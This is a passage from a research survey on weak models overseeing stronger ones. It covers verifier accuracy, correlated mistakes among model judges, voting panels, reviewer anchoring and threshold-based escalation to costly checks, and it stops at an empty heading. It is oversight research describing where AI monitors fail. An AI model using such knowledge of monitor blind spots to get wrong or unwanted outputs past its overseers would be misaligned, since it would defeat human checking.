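Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Overall, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems.

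On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it soon levelled off. In one group of these problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. Once a model can solve a problem, how well it verifies solutions depends on its ability to find subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning, which its solving score doesn't measure.

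Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the two gave similar gains in three situations. On very easy problems, both recognise correct answers and there are few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, both lack the knowledge to judge answers. When the generator is strong, both miss most of its mistakes. The gains in all three situations were at most about 10 points for either verifier, so a weak verifier can replace a strong one mainly where neither helps much.

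Having the stronger model check the weaker one looked better. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. In another test, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and GPT-4o checked them. This gave 95.4% accuracy, about the same as the 95.2% GPT-4o reached on its own, and GPT-4o used less than half as much text to check as to solve. Both results come from the same 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence about harder work. Still, they suggest that a developer with one strong and one weak model may do better by having the strong one check.

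These models are now old, and the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current ones. But the main trends stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiments with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B and with two other sets of instructions to the verifier. They also tried two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other verifiers, these got better at catching mistakes as problems became easier, but they too caught fewer of the mistakes made by stronger generators.

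### Should the checker come from another model family?

If a verifier misses a mistake because it would have made the same one, a different kind of model might catch it. Lu and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks with 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters, grouped into seven families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. They compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

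Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. As models became better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. After training for reasoning, Qwen models solved more problems and gained more from checking other families' answers, but gained less from checking their own.

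One explanation is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked an answer once before giving it, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to find the mistakes that remain.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted wrong answers more often from models whose solutions were similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families. They measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists were.

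Gains also depended on the type of task. They were larger for Sudoku, mathematics problems and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Anyone can verify a finished Sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Gains were smaller for questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) was also in the less verifiable group. There is a quick randomised check, but a verifier that doesn't use it has to redo the multiplication.

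When comparing model families, Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the solvers in a category, weaker and stronger ones together. Their results are good evidence against letting a model check itself, but they don't show how much it helps a weak verifier to come from a different family than a strong generator.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Language models tend to rate their own answers too highly, a bias known as self-preference. Many evaluations deal with this by choosing a judge that isn't one of the models being tested. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them.

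To answer this, they needed a measure of resemblance. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

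CAPA stands for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an earlier measure that looked only at whether both models were wrong.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, or about 1.3% of all questions. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, their CAPA score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice, so it also reflects similarities in the models'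 uncertainty.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

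They then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same in two other sets, one of 349 models and one of 71. In the set of 71, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. One pair, from the companies Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

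It isn't clear why mistakes converge. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explain little of it and that the trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Shared training data could presumably contribute. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are correlations. Testing for causation would require making a model's mistakes less like the judge's without making the model worse, and nobody has a good method for that.

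If models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, a weak model and a strong one should share fewer mistakes than two strong ones. This difference helps a weak verifier catch a strong model's mistakes only if the verifier is also able to judge the answer.

### How much does a different family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much making different mistakes is worth compared with making fewer. They had 15 models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims. The dangerous case is a false claim that both models accept, because nothing then alerts anyone to the mistake. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

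*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models accept 20% of false claims, this lower correlation reduces the share they both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using two models from the same family but lowering one's error rate from 20% to 15% would reduce that share by about the same amount.

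In practice, even this small benefit was unreliable. With one method of reading the models' judgements, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by family.

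These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. The models also judged fixed claims, and shared mistakes may be more common when models judge each other's solutions. The figures are therefore compatible with the larger effect Lu and colleagues found, especially since much of their comparison is with models checking themselves. A checker from another model family is probably worth using if it is equally accurate, but not if it is noticeably worse.

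### Letting several weak verifiers vote

Another way to make up for weak verifiers is to use many of them. If each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is more reliable than any one verifier, but verifiers often meet neither condition.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

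A majority vote cannot fix this, because most of the judges miss most of the mistakes. The vote would do even worse if the judges erred independently. If each of 14 independent judges caught a quarter of the invalid items, at least half of them would flag a given invalid item only about 4% of the time. The actual majority caught 19.2%, presumably because some mistakes were obvious enough for many judges to notice.

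Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto raises the valid share of accepted feedback only from 92.5% to about 94.5%, even though it requires 14 verdicts per item.

A veto depends on judges not making the same false objections. If each judge independently objected to 4% of valid feedback, four or more would object to the same piece only about 0.2% of the time. The veto rejected 4.5% of valid feedback, so the judges must often have objected to the same valid pieces. Setting the threshold at four also required human-labelled feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, far more than the panel, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

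If the aim is only to estimate a generator's overall accuracy, correcting for the judges' bias works better than the veto. Suppose that a judge accepts 96% of valid answers and 80% of invalid ones, and approves 95% of a new generator's work. The generator's accuracy *g* must then satisfy 0.96*g* + 0.80(1 − *g*) = 0.95, so it is about 94%. Jain and colleagues fitted equations like this to all 14 judges at once, using a small amount of labelled data, and estimated generators' accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points, while the veto was off by up to 2.8. But the correction cannot identify which answers are wrong, and it assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that these rates change when generators differ a lot in ability.

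### Giving better verifiers more weight

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some verifiers are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that weights each verifier's vote by its estimated accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver used 33 verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters to choose one. On average over four benchmarks, Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the first answer and 72.2% for the most common answer. Even a perfect verifier would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions all 100 answers were wrong.

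Verifiers' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, with correct labels for only 1% of the data. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three verifiers A, B and C are each as accurate on correct answers as on incorrect ones. If A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and their errors are independent, then A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Anyone who knows these three agreement rates can work backwards to the three accuracies without knowing which answers are correct.

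This step depends heavily on the verifiers being independent. If C is replaced by a copy of B, the two always agree, and the same calculation gives them both perfect accuracy and gives A, actually the best of the three, only 74%. Real verifiers are not exact copies, and Weaver discards poor ones and uses its few labels to check how many answers are correct. But a group of models that make the same mistakes would still look more reliable than it is. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples.

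"Weak" here means inaccurate, not less capable than the generator. The largest verifiers were about the same size as the model whose answers they scored. Saad-Falcon and colleagues came closer to supervision by a weaker model when they later trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of the full system's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. They trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

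### Many instructions, few models

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) tested more directly how well weak models check strong ones. The researchers created 20 verifiers by giving different instructions to two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. One verifier might check the mathematics step by step, while another looked at unusual cases. For each subject, they kept the combination of verifiers that worked best on practice questions. The stronger models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 16 answers to each question, and the method selected the answer that the most verifiers approved.

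The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "most common" column gives the result of choosing the most frequent answer among the 16, without a verifier.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o: one answer | GPT-4o: most common | GPT-4o: weak verifiers | Gemini 1.5 Pro: one answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro: most common | Gemini 1.5 Pro: weak verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.3 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 64.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
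| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.3 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |

The weak verifiers improved on a single answer in seven of the eight cases, which Lifshitz and colleagues present as weak models improving stronger ones. But for GPT-4o, taking the most common answer did at least as well on every benchmark, so the weak verifiers added nothing that GPT-4o could not get by comparing its own answers. They did add something for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each test had only 100 or 300 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

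In seven of eight comparisons, varying the verifiers' instructions worked better than repeatedly asking the single best verifier the same question. In the eighth, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% on GPQA with the repeated verifier and 49% with the varied ones. Summing the verifiers' approvals can help even if they aren't fully independent, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Twenty sets of instructions for two models probably give far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

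### How many votes is a panel worth?

A standard formula makes this precise. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine judges, which Gorbett and colleagues describe as frontier models. By the formula, the nine are worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their mistakes had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test, not 51.

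*SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, got a similar result from 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions. The panel carried about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with new instructions. The panel still did better than any single judge.

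Switching to better judges may not make their errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial "decision model", at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each company's higher-tier model. Some of the shared errors may come from unclear criteria or disagreement among the human graders rather than from the models.

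Counting votes won't reveal a mistake that every judge makes, but asking a second question sometimes can. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, and this can be detected without knowing the right answer. The test gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because it can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. Models trained to be consistent make mostly this kind of mistake, so the better a model is at avoiding contradictions, the less the test can find.

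## Does a weaker reviewer improve a stronger model's answers?

Unlike a verifier, a reviewer can correct mistakes, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. Zhang and Shrestha measured both effects on 2,500 mathematics problems, 2,500 general-knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. They arranged 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, into 48 pairs and had each model in a pair review the other's answers. Programs graded all the results.

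### Better than which model?

Studies of review usually compare the final answer with the generator's own, which doesn't show whether the reviewer would have done better alone. Llama-3.1-8B solved 41% of the mathematics problems alone, and review by Qwen3-8B raised this by 33.2 points, to about 74%. But Qwen solved 81% alone, so using it without Llama would have taken less computation and been 6.4 points more accurate.

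Most of the gain came from Qwen's own ability to solve the problems, which Zhang and Shrestha call capability transfer. To find out whether review adds anything beyond that, they also measure the gain over the stronger model: the accuracy of the final answers minus the accuracy of the better of the two models working alone. When the stronger model reviews, the two measures differ by exactly the capability gap:

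gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

For Qwen and Llama, the gain over the generator is the gap between the two models minus the amount by which the reviewed answers fall short of the stronger model working alone, or 39.6 − 6.4 = 33.2. A pair with a large gap can therefore show a large gain over the generator even when the reviewed answers score lower than the reviewer would alone. When the weaker model reviews, the generator is the stronger model, so comparing the result with the generator is the same as comparing it with the stronger model.

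### How often review helps

Review produced a statistically significant improvement over the stronger model's unaided accuracy in only 9 of the 96 directions, and the weaker model was the reviewer in eight of those nine. But weaker reviewers made the answers significantly worse in 22 of their 48 directions and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average. When the stronger model was the reviewer, accuracy was 3.1 points lower than it achieved alone.

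The table shows what happened when the weaker model reviewed, with 12 pairs in each subject.

| Subject | Average change (points) | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge | +0.1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Code | −4.0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Reasoning | −1.1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| All | −1.6 | 8 | 18 | 22 |

Review lowered accuracy more often when the reviewer was much weaker. It did so in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points, compared with 12 of the other 35. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's code and reduced its accuracy by 12 points. Seven of the eight successes came from pairs no more than 7 points apart, but among the 26 pairs with a gap under 8 points, review hurt as often as it helped, with seven pairs each.

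Averaged over the subjects, a weaker reviewer reduced the number of correct answers by 16 per 1,000 questions. It corrected 14 answers to questions that it could solve alone and the stronger model could not, but spoiled 25 answers to questions that only the stronger model could solve. On the remaining questions, where both models alone were right or both were wrong, it corrected 14 answers and spoiled 19.

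On 75 of every 1,000 questions, the weaker models working alone were right and the stronger model was wrong, but most of those correct answers were lost during review.

### Anchoring

When the weaker reviewer had solved a question alone and the stronger generator got it wrong, the final answer was right only 17% of the time, averaged over the pairs. In about two thirds of the cases where reviewers lost a correct answer, they switched to the generator's wrong one, which Zhang and Shrestha call anchoring. Stronger reviewers anchored too, and kept only 40% of their correct answers on questions the generator got wrong.

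In the paper's worked example, the reviewer is stronger than the model it reviews. The question is how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do (the divisors of 49 are 1, 7 and 49), and the largest below 1,000 is 31² = 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when working alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes could go up to 31, but then gave the same list ending at 29 and answered 10.

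A second look at the question isn't enough to make a weaker reviewer abandon its correct answers. In a set of 1,000 mathematics problems, Ministral-8B correctly answered 22 that the stronger Qwen3-8B had missed. It kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own work, but none when it reviewed Qwen's answers to the same problems. In that second review, 20 of its final answers matched Qwen's wrong ones.

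The original instructions told the reviewer to keep a correct answer, which might have encouraged deference. Zhang and Shrestha therefore asked the reviewer to solve the problem and state its own answer before reading the generator's. In the four directions they tested, reviewers kept 55% of the correct answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the original instructions. In mathematics, reviewers often skipped this step. Even when they answered first, the generator's solution was already in their input, so it could influence their answer.

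A separate call avoids this, because the model can commit to an answer before it receives the other one. But if its own answer is wrong, it will judge the other one against that mistake. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a search that repeatedly generated programs and kept those with the best scores from a few tests and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On one task, at least 90 of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored highly despite being wrong. When the judge compared the programs with a solution it had written beforehand, the number of wrong programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs. On another task the judge's own solution was wrong, and the same change raised that number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. A weak reviewer's own solution would often be wrong too.

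Zhang and Shrestha also tried a third call, in which the reviewer saw its own earlier answer beside the generator's. On questions that only one of the two models had solved, weaker reviewers were then right about 60% of the time, compared with 71% after ordinary review. They recovered more of their own correct answers but also went back to many of their wrong ones.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports a related asymmetry when a model sees answers from several others. Models abandoned many more correct answers when the others were unanimously wrong than when the others disagreed with each other. When the others were unanimously right, the effect on models' wrong answers was smaller. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

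Weaker reviewers cause an average loss of 1.6 points because they accept most of the stronger model's mistakes and overwrite some of its correct answers. Deference alone doesn't explain the loss, since a reviewer that copied every answer would have a gain of zero. Deferring is often sensible, because when only one of the two models is right, it is usually the stronger one.

Weak reviewers did well mainly by leaving correct answers alone. Among pairs with a small gap, when only the reviewer had the correct answer, successful and harmful reviewers passed it on at about the same rate (23% and 25%). But when only the generator had the correct answer, successful reviewers preserved it 92% of the time, compared with 72% for harmful ones.

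### Choosing between two independent answers

If reading the stronger model's answer makes the weaker model less useful, a designer can have the weaker model answer without seeing it. Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and trained a small classifier to choose between the answers. Its inputs included the probabilities the models gave to their own words, the length of each answer and whether the answers agreed. The weaker model's answer was returned only if the classifier rated it more likely to be right.

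Using two separate answers was, on average, 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review. It was significantly more accurate than the stronger model alone in 19 of the 48 pairs and significantly less accurate in none. It also took less compute than review in every pair. If compute is measured as the number of parameters times the amount of text a model reads and writes, the two separate answers take 1.9 times as much as the stronger model alone, while review by the weaker model takes 2.6 times as much. Review takes more because the reviewer has to read the generator's whole solution, which is often longer than the one the reviewer would have written. If writing counts four times as much as reading, the two methods take about the same amount of compute.

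The classifier has to be trained on questions with known answers, 1,000 per pair in mathematics and knowledge. A simpler rule that needs no such questions, choosing the answer whose words had the higher average probability, was 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone. Even the trained classifier captured only about 15% of what perfect choices would have gained. Jev, the commercial judge, did much better when it read both answers, choosing 4.1 points more accurately than the stronger model. The weaker models were therefore more useful for supplying second answers than for reviewing, but only when something else chose between the answers.

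Zhang and Shrestha tested no model above 72 billion parameters and ran nearly everything with extended reasoning switched off. In one check, they switched it on only for the reviewer, Qwen3-8B. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of its own correct answers to problems Llama-3.1-8B had missed, up from 77% without extended reasoning. When it reviewed Qwen3-32B, it still lost 21 of the 64 correct answers that only it had, 14 times by switching to Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. But extended reasoning had made Qwen3-8B the stronger model, since it solved 96% of the problems alone and Qwen3-32B solved at most 87%. When both models in a pair used extended reasoning, each solved at least 96% alone, so review could improve little. How anchoring affects a weaker reviewer that uses extended reasoning on hard problems is still an open question.

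### Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two much more capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in Codex), on 116 medium and hard problems from programming contests. After a model wrote a program, a reviewer that could not run code read the problem and the program and wrote the final version. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

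| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Codex | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Claude's reviews raised Codex's score by 18 points, to slightly below what Claude scored alone. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three that had failed and broke 13 that worked. Claude had failed on only ten problems, so even repairing all ten would not have made up for the 13 Codex broke. The review also raised the cost per problem from $0.23 to $0.38.

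The same arithmetic makes it harder to help any generator as it improves. If the generator is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of its correct ones, review helps only if

*f* × (1 − *a*) > *b* × *a*.

At Codex's accuracy, *f* has to be at least 2.5 times *b*, and at Claude's, more than ten times. An unchanged reviewer can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the generator improves.

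Xiang and colleagues inspected some of the programs by hand. In one case, Codex replaced a working solution that kept its numbers in a sorted list with a different design that failed. Claude's successful reviews more often fixed one detail and left the rest alone. Since the reviewer always had to write out a program, Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking it whether the draft needs changing.

This result comes from one pair of models and a small set of problems, and the harm from Codex's reviews was barely statistically significant. The capability gap may also be smaller than the scores suggest. In at least one case, Claude's "fix" only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading Codex's program. Codex also gained 13 points from reviewing its own work, so it could find many of its own mistakes on a second reading.

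### Choosing a reviewer

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it reviews. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two models that reviewed Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Alone, each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly, and Haiku 5.5 had answered 786. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 of Haiku 5.5's mistakes but changed 66 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 813 correct, more than either model scored alone. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 mistakes but changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 762 correct, fewer than either model scored alone.

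A developer who wants a good reviewer has to test the candidates, but doesn't need the correct answer to every test question. A question doesn't help with the choice if every candidate ends up with the same final answer, and checking can stop once one candidate is so far ahead that the remaining questions couldn't change the choice. Bui and Mai's method chose between the original answers and three reviewers. With 700 questions available, it needed the correct answers to about 223, on average, to find an option guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the best on those 700. On new questions, the options it chose were 2.9 points more accurate than a reviewer chosen by its accuracy alone.

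The method finds the best available option, which may still be bad. In a test on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, the researchers had to recheck only five to prove that two procedures were equally accurate, but each procedure got only eight of the 48 right.

### Letting the weaker model give advice

A weak model might do less damage if the stronger model keeps control of the final answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question and a weaker one criticise the answer. The strong model then revised its answer after seeing both its first attempt and the critique. The critic could simply point out that a condition was missing or that an extreme case needed checking, without knowing the right answer or finding every mistake.

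Critiques from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's score on 60 problems from a mathematics competition from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, although the critic solved only 40% alone. Critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's score on graduate-level science questions from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of about three questions. The improvement was much larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Phi-4's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

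The strong model got a second attempt only when it had a critique, so these comparisons don't show how much the advice itself contributed. Jin and colleagues' test with bad critiques suggests that the advice may have contributed little on IFEval. At least one of 16 responses was right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. The figure was still 88.0% when they chose critiques that had previously turned a correct answer wrong, where they could find any. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying again. But on the science questions, bad critiques eliminated the whole improvement, so the content of the critiques did matter there.

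Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. But the training used only critiques that led to a correct revised answer. Selecting those critiques required knowing which answers were correct, and a developer who knows that could use it to train the model directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak critic can replace reliable supervision.

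Advice also helps only if the stronger model acts on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Precise but Uncoupled* using copies of one model, so there was no capability gap. In a pipeline where a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors. However, the solver's next answer changed after only 34% of the useful critiques. When three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it, only 64% of warnings pointed to real errors, but 94% of the useful critiques led to a change. The three copies also solved more problems than the pipeline, 89.2% compared with 85.2%.

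The two arrangements differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that ignored advice caused the difference in accuracy. Forcing the solver to acknowledge each critique made its results worse, while placing the advice directly in its working text helped somewhat. Some resistance to a weak critic may be useful, since a strong model that acts on every critique will also act on the bad ones.

### Using a cheap check to decide when to pay for a better one

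A weak model can also help by sorting answers into those that need a costly check and those that probably don't. The costly check might come from a person, a laboratory test or a better model. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026), a weak verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. For scores in between, it runs the costly check and follows the result.

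Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Suppose also that a strong check carries a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one a loss of 4. Accepting an answer with score *w* then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *w*), which is less than 1 if *w* is above 0.9. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 4*w*, which is less than 1 if *w* is below 0.25. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to accept answers scoring above 0.9, reject those below 0.25 and use the strong check for the rest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with calibrated scores, some policy of this form is always optimal.

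Real scores are often badly calibrated, so their algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it goes:

1. The developer chooses two error targets. The system should accept at most a share *α* of the wrong answers without a strong check, and reject at most a share *β* of the correct ones.
2. The weak verifier scores each answer, and the system sends those between the thresholds to the strong check.
3. The system usually accepts answers above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one, but it sends a random few to the strong check as an audit.
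4. If the strong check finds that an answer is wrong, the system adjusts the upper threshold. If the answer is correct, it adjusts the lower one.

The audits are necessary because they are the only way to detect mistakes among the answers the system accepts. Without them, if the weak verifier gave every answer a high score, the system could keep accepting wrong answers indefinitely.

Let *η* be a small step size and *q* the probability that an answer with that score gets a strong check. When the check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by *η*(1 − *α*)/*q* if the answer scored above it, and falls by *ηα*/*q* otherwise. With a target *α* of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and audits of one in ten answers above the threshold, a wrong answer found there raises the threshold by 0.095. A wrong answer between the thresholds, where *q* is 1, lowers it by only 0.0005. Audits catch about a tenth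 of the wrong answers above the threshold, so dividing by *q* counts each one ten times. On average, the rises and falls cancel out when 5% of all wrong answers score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way in reverse, falling when the check finds a correct answer that scored below it.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of wrong answers that the system accepts is no more than

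*α* + (1 + 2*η*/*q*) / (*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / (*qN*)) + ln(4/*δ*) / (3*qN*),

where *N* is the number of wrong answers so far and *q* is now the lowest audit probability. The same bound holds for rejected correct answers, with *β* in place of *α* and *N* counting correct answers. The proof makes no assumptions about the weak verifier's quality or the order in which questions arrive, but it treats the strong check as always right.

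The guarantee is loose until the system has seen very many answers. With the settings above and 95% confidence, it allows the system to accept about 16% of wrong answers after 10,000 of them, and about 6% after a million. Actual error rates came much closer to the target in tests on mathematics problems, ending between 4.3% and 5.3% when both targets were 5%. These are averages over all questions, so the system could still make most of its mistakes on one difficult kind of question.

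The method saves more strong checks when the weak verifier's scores separate right from wrong more clearly. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the weak verifier scored one move at a time, giving every move a strong check solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold policy solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped more. The policy reached 60% accuracy there with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when every answer got a strong check.

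"Weak" here means cheap and unreliable. The weak verifier, DeepSeek-Chat, was probably more capable than GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers. A verifier weaker than the generator would presumably avoid fewer strong checks, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to tell from its correct answers. If the weak verifier's scores were unrelated to correctness, the system could meet two 5% targets only by accepting about 5% of answers and rejecting another 5% without a strong check, then sending the other 90% to the strong verifier.

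## Can a weaker model's labels train a stronger one?

A weaker model can have a more lasting influence on a stronger one by supplying its training data than by verifying or reviewing its work, which leaves the stronger model unchanged. Burns and colleagues tested this with language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained a small model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with the true labels and had it label the other half. They then used the teacher's labels to fine-tune a large model, the student, in a short round of further training on one task. In nearly every pairing, the student did better than its teacher, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization.

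### Results by task

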